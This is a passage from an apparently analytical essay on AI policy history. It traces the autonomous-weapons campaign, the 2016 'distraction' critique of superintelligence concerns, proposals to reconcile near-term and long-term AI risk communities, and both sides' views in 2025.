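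A future harm from AI could reach an official agenda without measurements. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no error rates and no confirmed victims. They argued that a machine could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and that there might be no one responsible when it killed the wrong person.

The campaigners were well organised. Human Rights Watch had helped to lead the campaign behind the 1997 treaty banning landmines, so it knew how to work with diplomats. The campaigners also had a single, easily understood demand for a treaty, and there was a forum whose job was to negotiate such treaties. That forum had set a precedent in 1995, when it banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. The laws of war also already required armies to protect civilians.

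Members of the catastrophic-risk community also campaigned against autonomous weapons. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter opposing them, which thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. Stix and Maas note that activists and lawyers concerned with near-term dangers had already worked on this issue for years with those concerned with long-term dangers. People worried about the distant future could evidently campaign when they had a clear demand and experienced partners.

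The comparison supports organisation over measurement as the explanation, but other factors also differed. Armed robots are easier to picture than superintelligence, and armies were already using drones. The existing laws of war also helped, which supports the second explanation as well as the third.

Getting onto the agenda did not produce a treaty either. The forum works by consensus, and in December 2021 its members failed to agree to start negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the opponents of a ban. Campaigners against police face recognition had the same problem, because the governments that would have to give up the technology wanted to keep it.

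### The argument that superintelligence was a distraction

Some in the catastrophic-risk community were "stepping carefully", but ethicists complained that the community was getting too much attention. In a June 2016 opinion piece for The New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford noted that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called the worry about catastrophe "a distraction from the very real problems" of discrimination by existing software.

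Crawford also objected to who was setting the priorities. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", who might have little else to fear from AI. She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced discrimination.

Crawford and Calo developed the argument that October. They wrote that hypothetical situations, such as superintelligence and the trolley problem, had dominated public debate about AI. The trolley problem is a philosophical puzzle in which someone must choose who dies, and commentators had applied it to self-driving cars by asking whom a car should hit if it could not avoid a crash. Crawford and Calo thought this question left out more useful ones, such as how safe a car should be before it is allowed on the road and whether public transport would be a better investment.

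They called such thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and proposed a "social-systems analysis" in which researchers from several disciplines would study a system's effects on everyone involved, at every stage from conception to regulation. They asked governments, foundations and companies to pay for this work. The $27 million ethics fund appeared three months later, though the timing doesn't prove that the article prompted it.

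The argument was fairly weak in 2016 as a claim about money. Spending on superintelligence did reach the millions, but the total of about $6.6 million was tiny compared with the AI industry. The argument was more plausible as a claim about press coverage, because famous people's warnings attracted journalists. It did not describe federal policy well, since the White House report published that same week asked agencies to check AI for fairness and set most concerns about superintelligence aside.

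Baum had replied to Crawford's opinion piece a week before the second article came out. He argued that nobody had to choose between the two kinds of danger, because some measures would help with both. Research on how to stop machines from causing harmful side effects while pursuing a goal could apply both to a military drone that might kill civilians and to a future superintelligence trading on the stock market. Better links between computer scientists and governments would also help, since computer scientists had less experience of policymaking than people in nuclear engineering or biotechnology. Baum's reply answered the point about competing priorities but not Crawford's complaint about whose fears were heard.

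Researchers also disagreed about timing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was not an existential threat because experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Andrew Ng, also a computer scientist, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now and whether such work could achieve anything.

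Later evidence has not supported a strong distraction effect. Besides the experiments on news headlines, Häggström cites a 2023 study that found AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of the year after that spring's open letters about extinction. Many other things could have caused the increase.

### Proposals for an alliance

Several researchers tried to end the quarrel between "presentists", who focused on near-term AI, and "futurists", who focused on long-term AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, thought that this was the wrong argument to have. He thought it more useful to distinguish people who developed AI for its intellectual interest from people who wanted it to benefit society.

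In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people worried about the distant future had reason to care about policies and partnerships formed around present problems, because these could affect how society handled advanced AI. People working on present harms could in turn use the other group's forecasting and emergency planning.

Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at Oxford and Cambridge, argued in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate choices:

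- **Capabilities:** whether to study existing AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- **Certainty:** whether to concentrate on well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Biased hiring software uses existing technology but could worsen inequality for generations. A researcher who studies that possibility fits neither the near-term nor the long-term camp. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* identifies the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI as a neglected area, partly because those two labels had obscured it.

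Stix and Maas made the most practical proposal in 2021. They borrowed a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. Countries with very different philosophies had accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. In AI, two people could support the same limits on publishing risky research, one because criminals could use it and the other because it could eventually help someone build a dangerous superintelligence. Other candidates for agreement were military AI, disinformation, and systems that secretly influence what people believe.

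The proposal was urgent because Stix and Maas expected early framings to become fixed and political moods to change. They also feared that policymakers would treat quarrelling experts as competing interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public dispute between two prominent scientists in 2003 had reduced a complicated subject to a caricature. Their example of success was a group of scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War. The group agreed on specific aims and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

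A few chosen examples can't show that unity generally works. Stix and Maas also recognised the drawbacks of their plan. An agreement without shared reasons may collapse when circumstances change. It may also produce only another vague principle, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, which would hide disagreements without changing policy.

All four proposals had at least one author at an organisation that worked on catastrophic risk. This may be because the catastrophic-risk side had more to gain, since governments were already acting on the other side's concerns. The Commission proposed the AI Act in the same year that Stix and Maas published, so their warning came after much of the EU's framework was in place. Some cooperation followed, including the joint opinion piece on general-purpose AI in 2022.

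### How the two sides saw it in 2025

In 2019 AlgorithmWatch objected to the passage on long-term risk in the AI HLEG's draft guidelines. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) that AlgorithmWatch took long-term risks seriously, but they still opposed making AGI the main focus of policy.

Part of their objection is mathematical. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. Loi and colleagues argue that this gives a false impression of precision, because the probability comes from experts' personal judgement rather than observed events. They also think such calculations overlook slower routes to disaster. For instance, human-rights abuses could weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against any large threat.

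Their account of power is almost the reverse of the one usually given for the years before 2023. They report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety, and that in 2022 its fellowship programme placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This suggests that the catastrophic-risk community had begun to build access it had earlier lacked, although one placement doesn't show that the community changed the senator's views. Bristow and colleagues note that some people on the safety side dispute that their side has more resources.

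Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published its own account in the same year. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that when the organization began funding this work in 2015, there "weren't many obvious interventions to make". It therefore paid for research, new institutions and training. Muehlhauser had described the same uncertainty in 2020, so this account is not just hindsight.

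The two sides still disagree about regulation. Berger and Oehlsen often find rules aimed at smaller-scale harms too restrictive and are usually sceptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks. Loi and colleagues argue that a focus on extinction suits companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. Their argument was a reasonable description of research grants, but it fits laws such as California's SB 53 less well. That law, which Berger and Oehlsen support, places safety duties on large AI developers. Berger and Oehlsen also report that AI safety efforts now face well-funded opposition.
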